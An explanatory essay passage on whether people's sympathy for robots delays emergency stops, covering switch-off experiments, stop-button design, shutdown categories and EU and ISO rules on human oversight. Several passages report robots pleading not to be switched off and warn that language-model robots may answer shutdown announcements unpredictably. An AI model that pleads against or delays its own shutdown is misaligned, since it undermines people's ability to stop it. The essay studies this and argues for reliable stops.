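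Accident reports cover the most important cases, but they are poor evidence about operators' sympathy for robots. The OSHA accidents involving the light sensor and the power switch did not happen because someone hesitated to press a stop button, so they are not evidence for or against an effect of sympathy.

Even when hesitation contributes to an accident, it may leave no trace. An investigator can examine a broken guard or a badly placed switch weeks later, but to find out that an operator waited a second too long, they would need to know when the fault became visible and when the operator pressed the button. Few witnesses could judge that to within a second. The operator may have died, or may be unwilling to admit the delay for fear of losing their job.

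Investigators also tend to look for causes that an employer can fix. They can recommend a new fence or a different switch, but it is less obvious what to recommend if an operator felt sorry for the robot. They might record this as human error, or as the over-familiarity that OSHA warns about. A worker who thinks that "old Bob" would never hit anyone is over-familiar with the robot, but if investigators recorded only that, they would leave out that the worker saw a mind in it.

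If accident reports never mentioned sympathy, that would mean little without some idea of how often investigators would notice it. Suppose, using invented figures, that sympathy contributed to one robot accident in 20, and that investigators recognised and recorded it in one in 20 of those cases. Only one report in 400 would mention it, and someone who read 100 reports would have a 78% chance of finding no mention. If investigators recorded it every time, that chance would fall below 1%.

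Accident files also omit cases that end without an accident. If sympathy makes an operator stop a robot early, as the colonel did, there is no accident report. The same is true when an operator hesitates and nobody gets hurt. The files could at best show the harm that anthropomorphism does, but not its benefits or the near misses.

Robot logs would be more useful. If a controller recorded when a movement left its planned path and when someone pressed the stop button, investigators could calculate the delay instead of asking about it. With enough records, they could identify the workers and robots with unusually long delays. The records wouldn't explain the delays, but researchers could use them to decide which cases to ask about first.

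### Trained operators and novices

The technicians' accounts differ sharply from the experiments in which about a third of participants at first hesitated to switch off a pleading robot. The technicians' experience may explain the contrast, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

| | Participants in the switch-off experiments | Bomb-disposal technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the robot | Minutes | Often months |
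| Robot | Small and talkative, with a face or a humanlike body | A remote-controlled vehicle |
| What the decision could do to it | Switch it off, in one experiment erasing its memory | Destroy it |
| Reason to go ahead | An experimenter's instruction or permission | Otherwise a person may have to approach the bomb |
| Evidence | What people did, and how long they took | What people remembered |

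The last row may matter as much as the first. Many of the students who hesitated might have said in an interview a year later that they had simply switched the robot off, and the technicians might show a measurable delay if someone timed them.

Another problem is that Carpenter's participants were a selected group. Roy told Carpenter that only three of the thirty people who began the preliminary course with him graduated. People who pass such training and stay in the job for years were probably better than most at acting under pressure before they used a robot. Participants also said they had received little hands-on practice with robots at the bomb-disposal school and learned mostly on the job. Their composure is therefore weak evidence that a training course would make ordinary factory staff similarly composed.

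Experience probably changes some reactions more than others. Surprise should fade quickly, since Aaron had seen robots spin in circles often enough to find it merely annoying. People who understand the machinery can also stop thinking that a robot has moods. In Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005), Mark Del Giorno, an engineer whose company built robots for the Army, said that people start to associate a personality with each robot, but that the impression comes from something like loose steering. He said he was "too close to the code to think of them as people".

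Fondness may not fade in the same way. Brady also knew that his robot's quirks came from loose or tight controls, but he still called it "honey". Carpenter found that technicians were more likely to name a robot and give it lifelike traits when they had spent a lot of time with it. A person can grow more attached to a machine while becoming less inclined to believe it has a mind, so this finding need not contradict the studies, cited by Bhatti and Robert, in which people stopped treating robots as humanlike after a while.

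If this is right, brief experiments with novices probably exaggerate how long an experienced operator would delay when a robot does something unexpected. They may also underestimate how unwilling the operator would be to scrap the robot, replace it or leave it behind. Researchers could test this by timing how long recruits take to make an emergency stop and to decide to send the robot into danger, first during their first week with it and again after a year. Selection could not explain a change in the same people, as long as the researchers also tracked down the recruits who had dropped out.

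## Designing robots and stop controls for people who see minds in machines

Manufacturers can't prevent operators from naming a robot arm or feeling sorry for it, but they can decide how much depends on someone pressing the stop button, what the robot does as the person reaches for the button, and how easily operators can practise using it. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people stopping a dangerous machine, so the case for most of them rests on indirect evidence or on how the machinery works.

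### Stops that need no decision

The most reliable measure is to take the decision to stop the robot away from the operator. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they can, then protect people from the remaining ones, and only then rely on warnings and training. A light curtain, which stops the robot when someone crosses its beams, belongs to the second step and works whether or not the operator sees a mind in the robot arm.

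Suppose, for illustration, that someone gets too close to a moving arm 1,000 times a year and the operator stops it too late in one case in ten. Without a light curtain, that makes 100 late stops a year, or 200 if anthropomorphism doubles the operator's failures. With a light curtain that catches all but one case in 10,000, there is about one late stop every 100 years, or one every 50 years with the doubled failures. Anthropomorphism still doubles the risk, but it adds only about one late stop a century instead of 100 a year.

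The reliability grades for stop functions don't account for the operator. Under ISO's grading scheme, a grade d protective stop must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. A grade c emergency stop may have up to three. Both limits apply to sensors, wiring and controllers, so an emergency stop that nobody presses doesn't count as a failure.

Cobots often work without a fence, and the people near them are protected partly by limits on the force and pressure of any contact. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 standard distinguishes between an arm pushing a person and an arm clamping a person's hand, because someone who is clamped can't move away. Even when the force stays within the limit, somebody has to decide how to free a clamped hand.

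People can also disable automatic protection. A worker may disable a guard because it keeps interrupting the job, and one who is sure the arm would never hurt anyone has another reason to do so. The EU regulation therefore requires guards that are hard to bypass.

### Separating the stop from the robot's behaviour

Once the operator presses the stop button, nothing the robot says or does should delay the halt. Designers can ensure this by keeping the software for speech, expressions and task planning out of the path between the button and the motors. That software may receive a signal that the button was pressed, but it must not be able to block or delay the stop.

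Under the European Union's regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while it learns. It allows software in safety systems, so a stop can run through a programmable safety controller, but that controller should not accept commands from the software that gives the robot its character.

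This measure doesn't directly make operators press the button sooner. Operators who know that the robot can't affect whether it stops might press sooner because they feel less need to let it finish a sentence, but no experiment seems to have tested that.

Multi-function buttons and confirmation messages are common on consumer devices, but both make it harder to stop a robot quickly. Nao's button has several functions, and many of Horstmann and colleagues' participants had trouble with it. A confirmation message is sensible when someone might delete a program by mistake, but on an emergency stop it would give the operator another chance to hesitate. ISO requires that a single action trigger the stop, which rules out a confirmation step.

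A spoken "stop" command has a different weakness, because it depends on the robot recognising speech in a noisy factory. It could be a useful addition to the red button but not a replacement.

### No reaction to a request to stop

Among the measures that act on people's feelings, keeping the robot silent when someone switches it off has the best evidence. Horstmann and colleagues' participants were far more likely to leave the robot Nao on when it pleaded not to be switched off. Their study doesn't show how much a plea would delay an emergency stop, but a plea serves no purpose in an emergency, so designers can leave it out.

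The robot has to stay silent both before and after someone presses the stop button, since Nao pleaded as soon as the experimenter mentioned switching it off. A scripted robot says only what somebody wrote for it, but one that uses a language model generates its own replies and might answer "I'm turning you off now" with something no engineer planned. Manufacturers need to check what such a robot says when people interrupt it, announce a shutdown or tell it that it will lose its memory.

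Operators may still need some information during a routine shutdown, such as that the robot will finish saving a file in ten seconds. A progress bar can show this without suggesting that the robot wants anything. Operators don't need the progress bar in an emergency, because designers must already have dealt with the effects of a sudden stop.

The advice to keep a robot's face neutral when someone wants to stop it is extrapolated from the results on speech, because none of the switch-off experiments varied facial expression alone. Blanking the face abruptly could itself upset people, since a brief shutdown distressed the bystanders in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Keeping the expression neutral and unchanged until the power goes off may be the safest choice.

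### Keeping the cues that help operators

Removing every lifelike cue from a robot would remove some useful ones, such as those that show people beside a moving arm where it will go next. For machines that learn and act with some autonomy, the European Union's regulation requires manufacturers, where relevant, to make the machine communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand. The machine should also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. A light or an arrow can also announce a movement, though a manufacturer could read the regulation as encouragement to add a face.

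Designers can reasonably judge a cue by whether it helps the operator predict what the arm will do. The robot-eye experiments suggest that eyes that turn towards the arm's next target may help, while purely decorative eyes don't. The same experiments give no reason to prefer eyes to arrows, which are less likely to make a robot seem aware of its surroundings.

A robot's movement can have effects similar to those of a face, so leaving out the face doesn't settle the matter for a designer. El-Helou and Pan (2025), in *The Social Life of Industrial Arms*, gave a robot arm without humanlike features a gaze-like way of turning towards people. Participants found the arm warmer and more competent when it directed more attention at them. Warmth might make an operator reluctant to stop the arm, and apparent competence might make them watch it less, so one cue could encourage both sympathy and overtrust.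 These are only possibilities, since the findings concern people's impressions of the arm and not how they stopped it. Still, a worker gains very little from an arm that turns towards them only to seem attentive, unlike one that turns to hand over a part.

### Names, wording and what operators know

Giving robots neutral names has no downside, but there is little reason to expect it to help much. In Roesler's experiment, calling a robot arm PR-5 instead of Paul made no reliable difference to general trust, and bomb-disposal teams gave their own names to machines that manufacturers had called TALON and PackBot. Banning nicknames would probably annoy the crew more than it would protect them.

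The manufacturer controls its own manuals, training videos and screens. "The robot is going to sleep" and "kill switch" both describe a stop as something that happens to a living thing. "The arm stops and holds its position" is more informative and doesn't invite the operator to pity the robot.

Training can also give operators facts that remove their reasons to hesitate. They could learn that a stop doesn't damage the arm or erase its program, provided both are true. These facts address pity, fear of breaking expensive equipment and worry about lost work, which is useful because a safety manager seldom knows which of them is holding a worker back.

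In Őrsi and colleagues' study, undecided students switched Nao off after similar reassurance. The reassurance also repeated the instruction, so the facts alone may not have persuaded them. Operators need to know these facts before an emergency, because they won't have time to read them at the button. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, advises against text labels on emergency stops and says people should recognise the control "without thinking".

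### Practice and permission

Practice should shorten delays caused by surprise and unfamiliar controls. Helander and colleagues' practised participants reacted faster than the people the robot surprised in the Japanese experiment, though practice may explain only part of the difference.

It is less clear whether practice also reduces reluctance. For *Somatic Safety* (2025), dancers worked closely with robots in five three-day workshops over 18 months. They gradually became more confident in physically handling the robots and learned to balance artistic expression with safety. The paper argues that safety depends partly on bodily skills and sensations, which often come before conscious thought. This supports letting operators rehearse pressing the real button, but the dancers weren't practising emergency stops, and few factories could spare fifteen days for training.

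Rehearsals should include situations people are likely to find hard. An operator who has only pressed the button beside an idle arm hasn't practised interrupting one that is talking or has almost finished a part. A trainer could introduce a harmless fault during normal work and measure how long the operator takes to stop the arm once the fault becomes visible. Operators who stop the arm for a false alarm should get praise, or they will learn to wait until they are certain.

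The European Union's regulation requires manufacturers to let users test safety functions where applicable, so a regular test of the emergency stop could double as practice. Such practice may become more important because the 2025 robot standard calls for a separate normal stop, for use at the end of a shift, for example. IBF Solutions says one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Workers who used to press the emergency stop every evening may now go for months without touching it.

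Operators also need to know that they may stop the robot on their own judgement. A clear instruction probably helps, since the direct orders in Bartneck's and Őrsi's experiments seem to have worked better than the permission Horstmann and colleagues gave. The simplest workplace rule would be that anyone may stop the robot without asking, but restarting it requires authorisation.

An employer can make operators more willing to use stop controls by never blaming them for an unnecessary stop. This would ease the pressure to maintain production, though it might not reduce sympathy for the robot. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work already protects workers who act against serious and imminent danger when they can't contact their superior, unless they were careless or negligent. But an operator who hears an odd noise may not know whether the danger is serious, and the exception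 for carelessness is unlikely to reassure them.

### A gentle shutdown or a fast stop

Oberlender and Erel recommend that engineers design the way a robot turns off, because students found the shutdown much less unpleasant when the robot's arm folded up than when it collapsed. Eighteen of the 20 students who saw the collapse wanted a different movement, and their suggestions closely resembled the fold, which they had never seen. People who turn off a robot every evening might well prefer the fold too.

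The motors stay powered until the fold ends, so the arm can still hit or trap someone. The fold also made the arm seem more alive and more intelligent, and nobody has measured whether that makes people slower to stop it.

Suppose an arm is moving at 250 millimetres per second when someone presses stop. If it slows evenly to a standstill in 0.2 seconds, it travels 2.5 centimetres. If its tip instead folds inwards for four seconds at the original speed, it travels a metre and may hit a colleague's hand. These stopping times are invented, but a fold slow enough to look like falling asleep will always take much longer than a quick stop.

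The stop categories differ in whether they leave any power for such a movement.

| Stop | Power to the motors | Could the arm fold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Off at once | No, although it may sag if it has no brakes |
| Category 1 | On until the arm has stopped, then off | Yes, as part of a planned shutdown sequence |
| Category 2 | Stays on | Only after the stop ends and a new command starts the movement |

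An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so the conflict comes from category 1. The first edition of ISO's emergency-stop standard, in 1996, already allowed a predetermined shutdown sequence. The current edition also lets an emergency stop trigger other functions, such as reversing a movement, to minimise the risk of harm. For example, a press could move back from a trapped hand.

The European Union's regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It permits "safeguard movements" only where they are necessary, which does not justify a movement that only makes the stop look kinder. An arm that folds up during an emergency stop adds a hazard if someone is within reach.

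A Category 2 stop can't solve the problem either. Under the regulation, a stop that leaves the power on is an "operational stop", which the control system must monitor and maintain, so the arm couldn't begin to fold without ending the stop.

Designers have more freedom with a routine shutdown because the regulation does not require a normal stop to be as fast as possible. The control must bring the machine safely to a complete halt and then cut power to the motors. A designer can therefore make folding the arm the last movement of the working day. Once sensors confirm that the area is clear, the arm folds slowly with all its protective devices active, stops and loses power. If someone presses the emergency stop during the fold, the emergency stop must override it.

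Such a parking movement also has practical benefits, regardless of how the arm looks to people. IBF Solutions notes that a normal stop should be safe, for example by not accidentally releasing the load. An arm that parks in a compact position with an empty gripper can't drop anything on the cleaner.

If the arm has two stopping behaviours, operators who watch it "go to sleep" every evening might come to see the emergency stop as violent and look for the gentle button when they should hit the red one. Brakes that hold the arm still during an emergency stop would reduce the contrast, because the arm would freeze instead of collapsing. The two controls should also look completely different, and operators should learn that neither stop harms the robot.

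Researchers could test this by having one group use a folding shutdown for several weeks while another uses a plain one. They could then stage a harmless fault and compare how quickly the groups make an emergency stop. If the first group were slower, the pleasant routine would pose a safety risk that researchers can't detect from people's descriptions of the movement.

Cutting power to a robot that balances on two legs can be dangerous, because the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO's draft safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots covers machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, describes this as a challenge that robots fixed in place don't pose.

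A humanoid robot might need to crouch for safety before its power goes off, even if this looks like lying down to sleep. Engineers would still have to decide what the robot should do when someone is underneath it or when there is no time to crouch.

### Whether robots should seem human

The dispute about humanlike design covers how a robot communicates as well as how it turns off. In *Aliveness and the off-switch in human-robot relations*, Sandry (2018) asks whether a robot's communication should reinforce the sense that it is somewhat alive.

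In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are tools which people own, and that treating them as persons takes attention, resources and responsibility away from human beings. She also took part in a workshop, convened by British research councils including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), that produced a set of principles for robotics. One principle is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that nobody should design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent.

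Bryson has also suggested making robots replaceable, for instance by backing up what they have learned, so that nobody has a reason to put a robot's survival ahead of a person's. A backup would have given participants in the iCat experiment one less reason to hesitate.

Kate Darling, who studied how long people hesitate before hitting a robotic bug, thinks the right design depends on the robot's purpose. In *Who's Johnny?*, a paper on how names and stories shape people's responses to robots, she argued that a companion robot can work better when people treat it as a social being. She would discourage attachment to military robots, because it may make soldiers reluctant to use them as intended.

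One objection to Darling's approach is that a robot may have several purposes. A care robot might comfort a resident in the morning and lift them out of bed in the afternoon, when staff may need to stop it as quickly as they would a factory arm. The manufacturer would usually declare what the robot is for, and manufacturers profit when customers become attached. The commentary on the British principles warns that a company could exploit this attachment by claiming that a robot has needs that cost its owner money.

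Defenders of Darling's view can reply that a plain design doesn't prevent attachment. Soldiers gave names and funerals to bomb-disposal robots, which are obviously machines. If people will anthropomorphize robots whatever the robots look like, designers may do better to plan for it than to rely on exposed cables to prevent it. People can also know that a robot is a machine and still get the benefits of anthropomorphizing it. The technician who called his robot Fido still described robots in mechanical terms.

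The commentary on the British principles does allow a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, as long as people can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is. The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest, and neither sees a reason for a welding robot to talk about its fears. They disagree mainly about robots whose work includes keeping people company, and about whether it is enough that users can find out the truth when many will never look for it.

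Another objection to humanlike robots is that deceptively realistic features can shape how people value human labour, as *Robots That Look Like Us* (2025) argues. If that is right, it counts against humanlike factory robots even if they don't make anyone slower to press a stop button.

EU law has adopted a small part of the transparency position. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide to recent amendments, confirms that this kind of obligation still applies from August 2026. But people can already see that Nao is a robot, and a duty to tell them wouldn't prevent it from saying that it is afraid of the dark.

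As a compromise, designers could let a companion robot tell jokes all day but have it respond to a stop request like any other appliance. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, a friendly conversation with Nao had no detectable effect on switching off if the robot then stayed silent. But participants had known the robot for only ten minutes, and after a year of company, someone may be reluctant to switch a robot off even if it says nothing.

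### What current rules assume about the operator

The main rules are at different stages, and they assume different people at the control.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Person at the control |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | In use; published in February 2025 | A working adult in a place closed to the public |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | A professional or a consumer |
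| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | For machinery, due to apply through new machinery rules by 2 August 2028 | Someone whose task is to oversee a high-risk AI system |
| ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing robots | Committee draft | People in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public |

On 7 September 2026, the EU listed ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard under its existing machinery directive. According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

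One of those legal requirements concerns ergonomics, which includes the physical and mental strain on operators. The European edition of the standard's first part adds to ISO's text a table linking this requirement to clauses on status displays, warning devices and robot controls. Neither that table nor the standard's list of main changes mentions reluctance to stop a robot. This approach is understandable, because engineers can specify the colour of a button more easily than they can account for a worker's feelings about a robot arm.

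The new regulation comes closer to addressing the problem. It starts to apply in January 2027, according to *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery* by FEES, a European ergonomics federation, and will require manufacturers to position controls so that people can operate them safely "without hesitation or loss of time". This requirement would apply to a stop button placed behind a cabinet, but probably not to one in plain view that a worker can't bring themselves to press.

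Some of the regulation's other requirements could help indirectly. Manufacturers must minimise operators' psychological stress, including stress from interacting with a machine in a shared space. An inspector could reasonably apply this to a robot that sobs when someone reaches for the switch. The regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring tasks that need long periods of concentration. This is relevant to overtrust because few people can watch a robot arm attentively for hours when it makes no mistakes, whatever they think of its abilities.

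Machines that learn and act with some autonomy must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. The regulation allows this data to be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies with the law. It doesn't require a record of how long a person took to act, although the data might help investigators measure how late an operator stopped a robot. The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for the military, such as the bomb-disposal robots that soldiers mourned.

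Article 14 of the AI Act is the only rule in the table that addresses a bias in the person overseeing the system. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. This fits the trust explanation, but the article has no equivalent warning about sympathy.

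Robot manufacturers will meet these requirements differently than the European Union first planned. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only some provisions apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the official reason, which was to simplify the rules for machinery that uses AI.

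The European Commission must now write the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into the machinery regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, lists the provisions the Commission must carry over. The list doesn't include the separate article that requires organisations using high-risk AI to give overseers the necessary training and authority. An operator's authority to stop a robot may therefore still depend mainly on workplace law and the employer.

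The oversight rules may not cover the features that make operators reluctant to stop a robot. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte says AI that only supports users or makes a product easier to use generally doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure could endanger people. A cobot's talking face would probably count as user support. Yet its pleas could make an operator slower to stop the robot even when the software is working as designed, so a search for dangerous failures would miss this risk.

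### Humanoids and homes

Standards for humanoids are less advanced. According to Novanta, work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which would put completion around mid-2028. Its scope excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, so it leaves out many of the people most likely to become attached to a humanoid.

Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard specifically for humanoids, HEIS 2026. It says HEIS 2026 certifies a robot's intelligence, whereas North American rules certify the application and the workspace. On that description, neither approach focuses on the operator's reactions.

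Prather, a critic within standards work, gives the clearest recognition of the problem. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook the emotional influence of humanoids and their use by untrained people. That influence could include reluctance to stop a robot. The presentation calls for new rules, so it doesn't yet oblige anyone to act.

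People who use robots at home may have the least training and the strongest attachment to them. ISO is revising its 12-year-old standard for personal care robots, and the proposal covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues that the proposal lacks limits and test methods suited to the complexities of people working with robots.

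It would be sensible for manufacturers to also test whether people are reluctant to stop their robots. A diagram in ISO's 1996 emergency-stop standard shows a person becoming aware that a stop is necessary and then, as a separate event, triggering it. Standards call for a button that is easy to find and reach, which is meant to shorten the time between the two. To measure whether a robot lengthens that time, its manufacturer could ask new users to stop it during a staged fault, with its voice, face and lifelike gestures active for half of them and disabled for the rest, and publish the difference.
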